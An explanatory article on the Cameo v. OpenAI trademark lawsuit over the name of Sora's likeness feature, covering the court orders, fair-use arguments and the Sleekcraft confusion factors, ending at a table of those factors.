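# Cameo v. OpenAI: The Court Order Against the Name "Cameo" in Sora

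## What is the dispute between Cameo and OpenAI about?

*Baron App, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* is a trademark lawsuit over the name of a feature in Sora, an OpenAI app that let people make and share AI-generated videos. The plaintiff, Baron App, does business as Cameo and runs an online marketplace for personalized videos from celebrities. On 14 February 2026, Eumi K. Lee, a federal judge in Northern California, barred OpenAI from using "cameo", or any confusingly similar name, for a product, service or feature within Sora. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) that the ban applies while the lawsuit proceeds and rests on Judge Lee's view that Cameo is likely to prove infringement.

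OpenAI had stopped using the name by then. It renamed the feature Characters after an emergency order from the same judge in November 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI must stop using ‘Cameo’ term, judge rules* (2026). It then closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The dispute began because two businesses used the same word for short videos of famous people, which they made in very different ways.

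### Two ways to get a video of a celebrity

Cameo opened in 2017 and has its head office in Chicago. Its *Plaintiff's Complaint for Trademark Infringement, Trademark Dilution, and Unfair Competition* (2025), which began the lawsuit, describes how the marketplace works. A fan chooses from thousands of actors, athletes, musicians and internet personalities and requests a video in which the celebrity might wish a friend a happy birthday, deliver a marriage proposal, roast a relative or read a script. Each celebrity sets a price. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, made hundreds of these videos at $1,500 or more each. Most of the videos are vertical, which suits watching on phones and reposting on TikTok or Instagram. People commonly call a personalized video of this kind a "Cameo".

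Cameo also sells products other than greetings from real people. In 2019 it added Cameo for Business, which makes custom advertisements with celebrities, and in 2022 Cameo Kids, which offers personalized AI-generated videos from animated characters in franchises such as *Sesame Street* and *PAW Patrol*. The company also uses generative AI to write descriptions of its talent, summarize reviews and run a search chatbot. Cameo Kids both helps and hurts Cameo's position in the dispute. It put Cameo in AI-generated video three years before the Sora app launched, and Cameo claims rights in its name for that service too. But it also weakens the contrast between authentic and artificial video that Cameo relies on throughout its complaint, because Cameo can promise only that the human celebrities in its videos really recorded them, not that all its videos are free of AI.

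OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation, for iPhone users in the United States and Canada. The app worked as a social network and ran on a new video model, Sora 2. Users made ten-second clips, shared them publicly or with friends, and "remixed" one another's, according to Axios's *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), presented the ability to put oneself and one's friends into videos as central to the app. The post now calls this feature "characters", but its original name was "cameos", the word Jackson used in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video* (2025) the day after the launch.

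To set up the cameo feature, a user made one short recording of their face and voice in the app, following a series of instructions. OpenAI used the recording to verify the person's identity, as a guard against impersonation, and the app used it to build a digital likeness, including the voice, that Sora 2 could place in any scene. The user then decided who else could use the likeness, and giving others permission was known as "opening" a cameo. Another user could then type a prompt and receive a clip in which the person appeared to do or say what the prompt described, with no further effort from the person shown. OpenAI later let people add pets and invented characters, and Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists the sharing settings for these, which ran from "only me" through approved people and mutual followers to "everyone".

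OpenAI told users in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that they could see and delete any video containing their likeness, including other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time.

A celebrity on Cameo makes a video for each buyer and collects a fee each time, whereas a celebrity on Sora recorded once and strangers then produced any number of videos, at launch for free. That difference is large for the celebrity but may be small for somebody who wants a birthday greeting from a famous person. OpenAI's safety rules made the two products more alike. The company took measures to block depictions of public figures, except those who had set up a likeness through the feature, so anyone who wanted a living star in a Sora video was supposed to use the part of the app that shared Cameo's name. People also used the feature for friends, pets and cartoon figures, and how much weight the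 celebrity videos deserve is part of the argument over confusion.

### From the launch to the lawsuit

Celebrities began to advertise their Sora likenesses on 9 October 2025, nine days after the launch. Jake Paul, a boxer and YouTube personality, announced on X that day that he was "the first celebrity NIL cameo user" on Sora (NIL stands for name, image and likeness). He also said he was an investor in OpenAI. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban told his followers the same day that his "Cameos" were open, and according to Cameo, hundreds of Sora users immediately began making videos with his likeness. Those videos carried a line advertising Cost Plus Drugs, a company Cuban founded. Cameo alleged that OpenAI had been recruiting celebrities by offering early access to the app and room for promotional messages of this kind. It made the allegation "on information and belief", which means that it believed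 the claim but did not know it at first hand.

Several of these people had already used Cameo. Paul was an early user of the marketplace. The comedian Ricky Berwick, who also opened his likeness on Sora, had made more than 3,000 personalized videos for Cameo's customers, and the online streamer Amouranth, another of the Sora group, had been on Cameo since 2021. Cameo stated in its complaint that Cuban was not on its marketplace, and pointed to O'Leary instead. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Lee mistakenly wrote that both Paul and Cuban had offered videos through Cameo, citing the complaint. The error matters little because her reasoning requires only some overlap between the two rosters, and Paul, Berwick and Amouranth were on both.

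Cameo sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter on 10 October, the day after the two posts, and asked it to rename the feature. OpenAI refused on 22 October. Cameo sued on 28 October and applied for an emergency order two days later. Steven Galanis, Cameo's co-founder and chief executive, said afterwards that the company had first tried to settle the matter "amicably", according to Engadget's *OpenAI can't use the term 'Cameo' in Sora following temporary injunction*. OpenAI's spokesperson told Engadget that the company disagreed that anyone could own the word "cameo" exclusively. This is close to the core of its legal defence, that it was using an ordinary English word in its ordinary sense.

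Cameo argued that OpenAI could easily have changed the name at that point, when only invited users could get into the app. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to fix "missteps" very quickly, and OpenAI had already blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made offensive ones. A quiet change became harder on 29 October, the day after Cameo sued, when OpenAI dropped the invitation requirement.

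Cameo is suing over the feature's name. It suggested that OpenAI could have called the feature "virtual likeness" or "avatar", and it did not ask the court to switch the feature off. Yet some of the harm in its complaint comes from the technology and would occur under any name. One of its exhibits is a Sora clip in which Paul's likeness says that "Cameo is useless now", because Sora can make people say anything. A rival that gives away synthetic celebrity videos would threaten Cameo's business whatever it called them, and trademark law offers no remedy for that. The case also does not concern anyone's consent to the use of their face, and no celebrity is a party to it.

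Cameo brought six claims, three under federal law and three under California law. The federal claims are infringement of a registered trademark; false designation of origin, or misleading the public about who makes or stands behind a product; and dilution, which is harm to a famous mark's distinctiveness or reputation and can be unlawful even if nobody is confused. The California claims are dilution; infringement and unfair competition under judge-made law; and violation of the state's unfair business practices statute. Cameo asked for preliminary and permanent bans on OpenAI's use of "Cameo" and "Cameos", a sworn report on how OpenAI had complied, triple damages, OpenAI's profits from the alleged wrongs, punitive damages and legal fees.

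### What a trademark owner has to prove

A trademark is a word or sign that tells buyers which business a product or service comes from. Trademark law protects that use of a word without giving the business ownership of the word itself, and a registration covers particular goods and services. Cameo listed four federal registrations in its complaint, two for the plain word and two for designs that include it. The plain-word registrations cover, among other things, software and a website through which people request personalized video messages from celebrities. These registrations are unlikely to affect a jeweller who sells carved cameo brooches. OpenAI faced a greater legal risk because it used the word for a tool for making short videos in which celebrities could appear.

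To win on infringement, Cameo must prove that it has a protectable ownership interest in the mark, that OpenAI used the mark in connection with goods or services, and that OpenAI's use is likely to cause confusion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California drew these requirements from the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and from earlier decisions under it.

Judge Lee dealt briefly with ownership and use. A federal registration is rebuttable evidence that the mark is valid and that its owner has the exclusive right to use it for the listed goods. Registration of a plain word also covers the word in every typeface, size and colour, so a different logo would not have helped OpenAI. OpenAI did not dispute that it had used the identical word on and in connection with the Sora app.

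Cameo must also show a likelihood of confusion, meaning that ordinary buyers would probably mistake the source or sponsorship of a product. Confusion about sponsorship counts even if a Sora user knows that OpenAI made the app but thinks Cameo licensed its name or joined as a partner. Cameo doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually confused, although it offered a few examples, or that OpenAI meant to mislead. It did accuse OpenAI of deliberately choosing the name to benefit from the goodwill Cameo had built. That accusation is more relevant to damages, since Cameo tied its requests for triple and punitive damages to deliberate wrongdoing.

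A plaintiff who proves all this can still lose to an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to establish. OpenAI relied on classic fair use, which applies when someone uses a word in good faith, only to describe their own product and not as a brand.

### Provisional orders and final judgment

A trademark case can take years to reach trial, and a competing name may harm the trademark owner long before then. American courts can issue two kinds of provisional order in the meantime.

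A temporary restraining order, the quicker and shorter of the two, keeps things as they are in an emergency until the court can consider a longer-lasting order. Judge Lee issued one on 21 November 2025, twenty-four days after Cameo sued, based on written briefs and a single hearing. She had little evidence before her, and she excluded some of it by upholding OpenAI's objection to new evidence in Cameo's reply brief. Her order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025), was set to expire at 5 p.m. on 22 December and required OpenAI to explain, at a hearing on 19 December, why a longer ban should not follow. At that hearing, Judge Lee said that she would not have a decision ready in time and extended the emergency order by 45 days, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended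 in IP Suit* (2025).

In February Judge Lee granted the longer ban, a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case proceeds. Courts apply essentially the same test to both kinds of order. The applicant must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without an order, that the balance of hardship tips its way, and that an order would serve the public interest. The orders differ in how long they last and how much the judge has seen before imposing them. After the November order, Cameo had until 1 December to produce more evidence, OpenAI had until 5 December to answer, and Cameo had a week after that to reply. Judge Lee therefore had more material in February than in November, but the parties had put the additional material together in about three weeks.

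A court decides whether OpenAI infringed, awards damages, or makes a ban permanent only in a final judgment, which usually comes after the parties have obtained documents and testimony from each other. Cameo has demanded a jury trial. A judge's prediction, at the preliminary injunction stage, of who will probably win does not bind the judge or jury at trial, so a company can win a preliminary injunction and still lose the case. When Judge Lee issued the emergency order in November, she considered only whether Cameo would probably succeed on trademark infringement. That was enough to justify the order, so she left Cameo's other claims, including dilution, for later.

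## Can a company stop others from using a dictionary word?

After each of Judge Lee's two orders, an OpenAI spokesperson disputed that anyone could claim "exclusive ownership over the word 'cameo'". Tech Edition (2025) reported the first statement in November 2025, and Wong's *OpenAI blocked from using Cameo name for its AI video features*, which covered the longer ban for the *Los Angeles Times*, reported the second in February 2026. The spokesperson attributed the ownership claim to Cameo's complaint, but the complaint is narrower. Cameo claimed an exclusive right to the word for the goods and services in its registrations, plus unregistered rights for a few related services, such as custom advertisements for businesses, and this would not stop a film critic from writing about Alfred Hitchcock's cameos.

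OpenAI's statement also treats two legal questions as one. The first is whether Cameo has a valid and strong trademark, which depends on how the word relates to Cameo's own service. Cameo chose an ordinary English word that comes close to describing what it sells. The second is whether OpenAI used the word merely to describe the Sora feature, which depends on how the word relates to that feature. OpenAI could lawfully use the word that way even if Cameo's trademark is strong.

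### How the law ranks words

American courts sort words into five categories by how directly they describe the product. The ranking comes from *Abercrombie & Fitch v. Hunting World*, a 1976 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. A word's category depends on what is sold under it, so "cameo" could fall into four of the five. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Step | How the word relates to the product | "Cameo" as the name of | Protection |
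|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | It is the ordinary name of the product | Carved brooches | None |
| Descriptive | It directly states a quality or feature | An agency that books film stars for one-scene roles | Only after buyers come to recognize it as a brand |
| Suggestive | It hints at the product, and the buyer has to make the connection | A portrait photographer's studio | From the start |
| Arbitrary | It is a real word with no connection to the product | Car tyres | From the start, and strong |
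| Fanciful | The seller invented it | Nothing, because the word already existed | From the start, and strongest |

The ranking protects competitors as well as trademark owners. If one vineyard owned the word "wine", the others could not say what was in their bottles. That is why, as Milov (2021) explains, no amount of advertising can turn a generic word into a trademark. Competitors have less need for words further along the scale. A tyre company, for example, can describe its products without using "cameo".

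In the *Abercrombie* case, Abercrombie & Fitch, then a sporting-goods retailer, had registered "Safari" as a trademark and sued a competitor, Hunting World, for using the word on hats and boots. The appeals court held that "safari" had become generic for a style of hat and jacket, so Abercrombie could not stop others from using it for those. The trademark was valid for boots, but Hunting World could still sell "Camel Safari" and "Hippo Safari" boots because the trial judge had found that it used the words purely to describe them. OpenAI hoped for much the same result in its dispute with Cameo.

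The Lanham Act lets a business register a descriptive word as a trademark after showing that buyers have come to recognize it as a brand, according to the law firm Ladas & Parry. Lawyers call this acquired distinctiveness or secondary meaning. Alt Legal notes that the kinds of proof that usually succeed include sales growth after campaigns built on the name, advertising budgets, and advertisements that tell shoppers to look for the name. The owner of a suggestive word doesn't need this proof, so it matters a great deal whether a word describes a product or only hints at it. Courts have not drawn that distinction very consistently.

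Milov's example of a descriptive trademark is "5 Minute Glue". But in *Innovation Ventures v. N.V.E.* (2012), a federal appeals court held that "5-hour Energy" was suggestive because a buyer still had to work out whether the energy would come from food, a drink or something else. Beebe (2018), in the casebook *Trademark Law*, teaches the distinction between descriptive and suggestive marks by pairing that decision with *Zatarain's v. Oak Grove Smokehouse* (1983), about a coating mix called "Fish-Fri". Lu (2025), in *Categorization of Word-Mark Distinctiveness*, accuses the federal courts of "poor reasoning" on the subject.

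The *Zatarain's* court used four tests: the word's dictionary definition, how much imagination a buyer needs to connect the word with the product, whether competitors need the word, and whether others in the trade already use it. For Cameo's service, the result is close but leans in Cameo's favor. Dictionaries connect the word with brief appearances by celebrities, which is similar to what Cameo sells. But unlike a film cameo, a celebrity's birthday greeting isn't a small part of a larger work, so a customer needs a little imagination to connect the name with the service. Competitors can use "shout-out" or "personalized celebrity video" instead. Judge Lee's November order cites no evidence either way on whether others in the trade use the word.

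### What Cameo's registrations prove

Cameo relies on four registrations, out of 25 trademark filings that Gleanmark's *BARON APP, INC* lists for the company. Cameo says that three of them, Nos. 6,113,018, 6,026,358 and 6,026,359, have become incontestable. An owner can claim that status after using the trademark continuously for five years following registration. The registration then becomes conclusive evidence that the trademark is valid, with some exceptions. In *Park 'N Fly v. Dollar Park and Fly* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot defeat an incontestable trademark by arguing that it is merely descriptive. The defendant can still argue that the word has become generic or plead fair use.

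OpenAI thus had little room to attack the validity of those three registrations. But Judge Lee based her finding on the fourth, No. 6,369,961, which looks formally weaker. Cameo applied for it on 18 September 2020 and obtained it on 1 June 2021, according to TrademarkDir's *CAMEO Trademark*, so it could not have become incontestable before June 2026, months after both of her orders.

Judge Lee had to assess the trademark's strength as well as its validity, because strength is one of the Sleekcraft factors that courts use to judge likelihood of confusion. For that purpose, the younger registration was more useful than the three older ones. The US Patent and Trademark Office had granted it without asking for proof of public recognition, and courts treat that as evidence that the word is at least suggestive. Incontestability is not evidence of that, because a descriptive word can become incontestable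 too. In *Entrepreneur Media v. Smith* (2002), the publisher of *Entrepreneur* magazine held an incontestable registration for its title. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that this did not oblige it to treat the trademark as strong and did not let the publisher keep the word for itself.

OpenAI supplied the fact about proof in a footnote to its brief, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited in November. Judge Lee did not say on what basis Cameo had obtained the other three registrations. One of them, No. 6,026,358, took longer. Cameo applied to register that stylized version of the word on 10 May 2017 and obtained the registration on 7 April 2020, according to Gleanmark's *CAMEO Trademark*.

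The refusals that OpenAI put before the court date from 2017 and 2018, within those three years. The letters quoted dictionary definitions of "cameo", as examiners usually do when they find that a word describes what the applicant sells. If Cameo overcame the refusals by proving public recognition, the older registrations would support OpenAI's view that the word began as a description. That would also explain why Judge Lee passed over those registrations, though her order leaves the point open. The trademark office may accept five years of substantially exclusive use as proof of recognition, but Cameo had been in business for only about three by April 2020. On this theory, it would have needed sales and advertising evidence like that listed by Alt Legal.

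This history gave OpenAI a reasonable argument that the mark was weak. Courts presume that a registered mark is distinctive partly out of respect for the trademark office's judgment, and that judgment seems to have shifted on "cameo". But an examiner's refusal is an initial position that the applicant can answer, and the office did eventually register the word. Judge Lee addressed this in one sentence, writing that OpenAI had not rebutted the evidence "at this stage". She discussed the refusal letters only later in the order, as a source of dictionary definitions, and did not consider whether they weakened the presumption.

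Judge Lee also found, provisionally, that the public knows the name well. Cameo pointed to thousands of press articles, a place on *Time* magazine's 2018 list of "50 Most Genius Companies", more than 100 million views of its social media posts in a year, and jokes on *Saturday Night Live*. Most of this came from Cameo's own complaint, and the judge noted that a court does not need such evidence so early in a case. In January 2026, OpenAI was arguing that Cameo lacked the name recognition for a trademark claim, according to Law360's *Baron App, Inc. d/b/a/ Cameo v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Recognition only adds to the strength of a suggestive word. It would matter much more if a jury decided that "cameo" describes celebrity videos, because Cameo would then have to rely on recognition or on its incontestable registrations.

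### The defence of classic fair use

Even the owner of an incontestable trademark must allow classic fair use. For this defense, OpenAI had to show that it would probably be able to prove it used "cameo" in good faith, only to describe its feature, and not as a trademark. In November, Judge Lee decided that OpenAI would probably fail to prove it used the word only to describe the feature, and so did not rule on the other two conditions.

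She relied on *Fortune Dynamic v. Victoria's Secret* (2010) to decide what counts as descriptive use. A shoe company that owned the trademark "Delicious" had sued Victoria's Secret over a pink tank top with the word across the chest, which the retailer used to promote beauty products. The Ninth Circuit said that a defendant must have used the word in its primary, descriptive sense, not merely to hint at the product. The scope of the defence depends on how purely descriptive the use was and whether other words were available.

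OpenAI argued that it had used "cameo" in its dictionary sense, to describe a feature for making "short video appearances of people". It relied mainly on the refusal letters of 2017 and 2018. This was shrewd because it used the trademark office's earlier view of the word against Cameo. But it also made OpenAI's argument depend on the exact wording of the definitions in those letters, and Judge Lee examined those definitions one at a time.

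One definition in the letters was "a brief appearance of a prominent actor or celebrity", for example in one scene of a film. Judge Lee found that this definition did not describe the Sora feature, because people also made videos with no celebrity in them. She relied on OpenAI's own statement in its brief that users could put themselves, their friends or their pets into any scene.

Another definition, a literary one, was a short piece of writing or film that "brings into delicate or sharp relief" what a person, place or event is like. OpenAI did not explain how its feature fitted this definition, and it is hard to see how it could have, since a ten-second clip of somebody riding a dragon shows little about what that person is like.

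OpenAI also offered a verb definition, to "make a brief appearance, as in a film", and said that the trademark office had relied on this exact meaning. Of the three definitions, this one is the closest to what Sora did, and it doesn't mention celebrities. Judge Lee rejected it in a footnote because OpenAI had not shown her where it appeared in the evidence. She also doubted that it would help, because the feature was not limited to celebrities or characters who appear briefly in a film. She concluded from the definitions that "cameo" means more than a short video appearance.

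The definition about a prominent actor or celebrity did not describe Sora because Sora let anyone in, but it comes closer to describing Cameo's marketplace for celebrities and other public figures. The argument that defeats OpenAI's defence therefore lends some support to OpenAI's other complaint, that Cameo's trademark is descriptive and weak. Cameo can reply that its customers do not buy a scene in a film, and it has the presumption from its fourth registration. But it would be wise not to rely too much on the dictionary at trial.

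Judge Lee added that people may now associate "cameo" with short videos of a person, especially online. But none of the dictionary definitions before her included that meaning, so she wrote that the association "may have derived from" Cameo's own trademark. If she is right, OpenAI was borrowing a meaning that Cameo had spent eight years creating. Her evidence was thin, because she relied on a handful of definitions, and dictionaries are slow to record how people talk online. A survey, or a search of social media posts from before 2017, would have been a better test.

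The remark is also risky for Cameo. A company can lose a trademark, even an incontestable one, if the public comes to use it as the ordinary name for a kind of product, whoever makes it, as happened with "escalator". Cameo claimed in its complaint that its name "has become synonymous with personalized celebrity videos", which is a risky thing to say in a case about losing control of a word. In *Elliott v. Google* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a name does not become generic just because people say "google" to mean searching the internet. The test is whether the public chiefly understands the word as one company's brand. Customers can say "I got him a Cameo for his birthday" without harming the trademark, provided they have a particular company in mind. If millions of Sora users had kept talking about their cameos, fewer people might have associated the word with one company.

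### What the February order added

In February 2026 Judge Lee rejected the descriptive-use argument again, on a fuller record. She found that the name "suggests rather than describes" the Sora feature, according to *OpenAI forced to rebrand “Cameo” feature after trademark ruling*, by the trademark services firm Trama. This finding defeats OpenAI's defence because it concerns the link between the word and OpenAI's feature. Whether the law protects Cameo's trademark without proof of recognition depends on the link between the word and Cameo's marketplace, which in November rested on the fourth registration. Trama concluded from the finding that "cameo" has this protection, but the finding alone doesn't establish that.

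She had also become more certain about where the usage came from. In November she had written that the online meaning may have derived from Cameo's trademark. By February she wrote that OpenAI "uses it in a manner derived from" that trademark, in a passage that Creative Collaboration reproduced. There she also called "cameo" the "app-defining feature" with which OpenAI promoted Sora. That description bears on whether OpenAI used the word as a trademark, a condition she had left undecided in November, because a company that builds its advertising around a word is using it as a brand is used, to attract customers.

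The ban reported by Bloomberg Law covers the word "cameo" only as a name within Sora. That is consistent with the view that nobody owns the word, and OpenAI could have accepted such a ban in principle while disputing that the facts justified it.

### How well the reasoning holds up

OpenAI's best argument is that the feature fits the ordinary meaning of "cameo". People say that a neighbour's cat made a cameo on a video call, even though the cat isn't famous. A Sora user whose friend typed a prompt appeared for a few seconds in a production someone else had devised, which can fairly be called a cameo. The definitions allow for this more than Judge Lee did. Two of them mention films after the words "as in", which normally introduce an example, but she treated the example as a limit when she objected that the feature was not confined to people appearing in films.

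OpenAI could also argue that the judge's test for a description was too strict. She rejected the celebrity definition because it did not fit every video that people made with the feature. Yet a word can describe a product by naming one important quality, and trademark examiners routinely refuse applications on that basis. On this reading, "only to describe" limits the purpose for which a defendant may use a word, but doesn't require the word to be true of every item the defendant offers.

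The Supreme Court's decision in *KP Permanent Make-Up v. Lasting Impression* (2004) helps OpenAI on a different point. Both companies in that case sold pigments for permanent make-up, a form of cosmetic tattooing. Lasting Impression had an incontestable registration containing the words "Micro Colors", and KP used "microcolor" in its advertising. The Ninth Circuit had required KP to show that its use was unlikely to confuse customers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the trademark owner must prove likely confusion, and that a defendant who pleads fair use does not have to disprove it. A use can be fair even if it causes some confusion, because a business that adopts a descriptive term as its brand accepts that others will go on using the term. The Court left judges free to consider the extent of the confusion when deciding whether a use is fair.

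After *KP Permanent*, Cameo could not defeat the defence simply by pointing to confused customers. But the decision protects only defendants who used a word descriptively, and Judge Lee found in November that OpenAI probably had not. Her ruling against the defence did not depend on her findings about confusion, so OpenAI would have to win the dispute over the word's dictionary meaning before *KP Permanent* could help it.

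Cameo has a strong reply to that argument, based on how OpenAI used the word. In ordinary English, a cameo is an appearance that a person makes in something. In the Sora app, a cameo was also the stored likeness that a user recorded once and then "opened" to others. Within weeks of the launch, Barkin (2025) used the word this way in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, explaining that a user could "upload a cameo of themselves". People don't upload or open a guest appearance, and no definition that OpenAI offered covers a likeness kept on a company's servers. Getting from the dictionary meaning to this one takes a little imagination, which is the usual mark of a suggestive word. Barkin also put "cameos" in quotation marks when introducing the feature, as writers often do with a company's own label.

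OpenAI also had other words available. Cameo suggested "virtual likeness" and "avatar" in its complaint, and OpenAI chose "Characters" soon after the November order. Under *Fortune Dynamic*, having alternatives weakens the defence, although Judge Lee quoted that part of the test in November without analysing the alternatives herself. This point should not decide the case on its own, because a business entitled to describe its product may pick the liveliest accurate word, and few people would say "virtual likeness" to their friends. Still, "Characters" shows that OpenAI could explain the feature without "cameo", which makes its use of the word look more like branding than necessity.

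OpenAI is probably weakest on whether it used "cameo" as a brand. In *Fortune Dynamic*, the Ninth Circuit considered how prominently the defendant displayed the word and whether it tried to keep people from reading it as a trademark. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Can’t Legally Use the Word ‘Cameo’ in Sora Now* called cameos the app's "most hyped-up feature". OpenAI could answer that the brand was Sora, whose name and logo it stamped on videos of real people, and that "cameo" was a label inside the app, much as "stories" is on other social networks. That answer has some force for a word in a menu, but less for one at the centre of a launch campaign. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers and their clients, cites the dispute as a warning that companies underestimate the legal risk in naming a feature.

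The remaining condition, good faith, was still unresolved after November. Cameo could point out that OpenAI kept using the name after receiving Cameo's letter of 10 October. OpenAI could answer that knowing about a trademark doesn't mean trying to profit from it, and that a company has no reason to stop using a word when somebody objects if it sincerely believes the word describes its product. Judge Lee gave OpenAI's intent no weight in her November findings on confusion, because intent depends on facts the parties had yet to explore.

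No higher court has reviewed any of this. OpenAI appealed the February order to the Ninth Circuit but then dropped the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported. In *Fortune Dynamic*, the decision Judge Lee relied on most, the Ninth Circuit thought a jury should decide whether the use of "Delicious" was fair use. If Cameo's case reaches a jury, OpenAI can make the dictionary argument again and this time cite a source for its best definition.

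## Why did the judge expect people to be confused?

Judge Lee decided that Cameo would probably prove a likelihood of confusion, the last part of its infringement claim, before she turned to the fair-use defence. Her analysis of confusion takes up more than a third of her November order. OpenAI did not dispute that it used the same word as Cameo, so the two sides argued over whether the word would mislead ordinary people.

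### Forward and reverse confusion

In forward confusion, buyers think the newcomer's product comes from, or is endorsed by, the earlier owner of the mark. For example, someone who opened Sora in October 2025 and saw a feature called "cameo" might have assumed that the celebrity-video company had built it or licensed its name. In reverse confusion, a larger newcomer becomes so prominent that buyers think the earlier owner's product comes from the newcomer. A teenager who learned the word from Sora and later came across Cameo's marketplace might take it for an OpenAI business or an imitation of one.

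Cameo alleged both forward and reverse confusion. For forward confusion, it pointed to OpenAI's many deals with well-known companies, including Walmart, Reddit and *The Washington Post*. People who had read about a new OpenAI partner nearly every week could easily assume that Cameo was the latest. For reverse confusion, Cameo relied on the difference in size between the two companies. OpenAI had reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in September 2025 and had a reported valuation of $500 billion. Cameo feared that people discovering its marketplace would assume OpenAI was behind it.

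Forward confusion depends mainly on what Sora's users and viewers believed, and reverse confusion on what Cameo's present and future customers believed. Courts also measure the strength of the mark differently for each type of confusion. A well-known earlier mark makes forward confusion more likely, because more people will think of its owner when they see the word elsewhere. For reverse confusion, courts compare the distinctiveness of the earlier mark with the commercial strength of the newcomer's mark, as the Ninth Circuit did in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2025), another naming dispute involving OpenAI.

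A company can therefore succeed on one theory of confusion and fail on the other. On 3 February 2026, eleven days before Judge Lee's second order, a magistrate judge in the same district let the haircare brand Saints & Sinners continue its infringement claim against the skincare business Skin Saint but threw out the part based on reverse confusion, according to the blog post *conducting dueling internet searches converts attys into fact witnesses in TM case* (2026).

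Judge Lee based her November order on forward confusion, the theory she said she would focus on. She described reverse confusion in a footnote but did not rule on it. Chambers told lawyers that the order reflected a "classic reverse-confusion problem", which fairly describes the two companies' sizes but not the judge's reasoning. The mistake is understandable, since small companies that sue very large ones over a name often plead reverse confusion. According to Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says*, a California software company made that claim against OpenAI in October 2026 over Astra, the name of OpenAI's flagship AI model, alleging that the launch threatened to make the earlier user look like a copycat.

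The February order also seems to rest on forward confusion. Wong says Cameo feared that people would associate OpenAI's feature with the marketplace and so connect the marketplace with "AI slop". In *OpenAI's Video App Can't Use 'Cameo' As TM Case Proceeds*, Eslinger (2026) likewise says Cameo argued that its reputation with consumers was under threat. Neither Wong nor Creative Collaboration, which reproduced the longest passages from the order, mentions a ruling on reverse confusion. Cameo may still be able to raise that theory at trial.

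### Two birthday greetings from Jake Paul

The judge's main example was a "happy birthday" message from a celebrity such as Jake Paul. On Cameo, a woman can pay Paul to record a message for her brother that includes his name and perhaps a joke about him. On Sora, she could type much the same request as a prompt and get a generated clip for free.

Either way, she ended up with a short vertical video in which Paul seemed to speak to her brother, and she could text it to him or post it on TikTok. She could also call it "a cameo," because Cameo's customers and Sora's users both called their videos that.

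The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in November that the Sora greeting "may be indistinguishable" from an authentic one. OpenAI's brief had made that finding easier by describing its own videos as "hyperreal". The example supported the judge's finding that the two services were related, which she weighed heavily in Cameo's favour. Products count as related if they complement each other, sell to the same class of buyers, or are similar in use and function, even if they don't compete directly. Two videos that serve the same purpose at a birthday party are similar in use and function, even if the recipient values one far more.

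The resemblance between the videos made the shared name more confusing, though it was not itself an infringement, since the lawsuit is about the name. People know that Delta the airline and Delta the tap maker are separate businesses because planes and taps are unrelated. Someone looking at two Jake Paul greetings, both known as cameos, would not have had such a difference to go by.

Sora's users and the people who saw their videos could also have been confused about different things. The woman who typed the prompt knew she was using Sora, so she could be wrong only about whether Cameo was a partner. Her brother, or a stranger who saw the clip on TikTok, might not have known where it came from. The Ninth Circuit lets courts count confusion among people who see a product after someone else has obtained it. Judge Lee didn't separate users from viewers, but her reasoning covers both.

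One weakness of the example is that Cameo sells the fact that the celebrity really made the video, and a customer who pays hundreds of dollars for that may not want a simulation. Judge Lee acknowledged that she had no evidence on whether the customers for genuine celebrity videos overlapped with the customers for AI-generated ones. She addressed this gap under a separate heading, marketing channels, and still gave relatedness heavy weight. The two findings are consistent because products can be related by function alone. But if OpenAI could show that hardly anyone shopped for both, a jury might well find the services less closely related than she did.

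### The eight Sleekcraft factors

Relatedness is one of the eight Sleekcraft factors, named after a 1979 case in which the maker of Slickcraft boats sued the maker of Sleekcraft boats. The Ninth Circuit treats the factors as a flexible guide rather than a tally, and a plaintiff can win with strong showings on only some of them.

This table sets out how Judge Lee applied the factors in November 2025.

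| Factor | Question | Evidence in November 2025 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | How distinctive and how well known is the earlier mark? | The trademark office had registered the word without requiring proof of recognition, and Cameo cited press coverage and a large social media audience | Favoured Cameo |
| Relatedness of the products | Do the products complement each other, sell to the same buyers or do a similar job? | Both services supplied personalized celebrity videos, and some were almost impossible to tell apart | Heavily favoured Cameo |
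| Similarity of the marks | How alike are the marks as people meet them in the marketplace? | OpenAI used the identical word, and people saw it in the app and on social media | Favoured Cameo |
| Actual confusion | Has anybody already made the mistake? | People had mistakenly tagged Cameo's accounts, and at least one Sora user had contacted Cameo for help | Marginally favoured Cameo |
| Marketing channels | Do the businesses share customers and advertise in similar ways? | The judge had nothing on shared customers and too little on Cameo's marketing | Neutral |
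| Type of product and buyer care | Would a reasonably prudent person take the time to tell the products apart? | Both companies offered short entertainment videos to the general public | Favoured Cameo |
| Intent | Did the newcomer choose the name in order to mislead people? | The judge gave this no weight because it depended on facts still to come out | Neutral |
| Product expansion | Is either business likely to move into the other's market? | The services arguably competed already, and the judge had no evidence of further expansion | Neutral |

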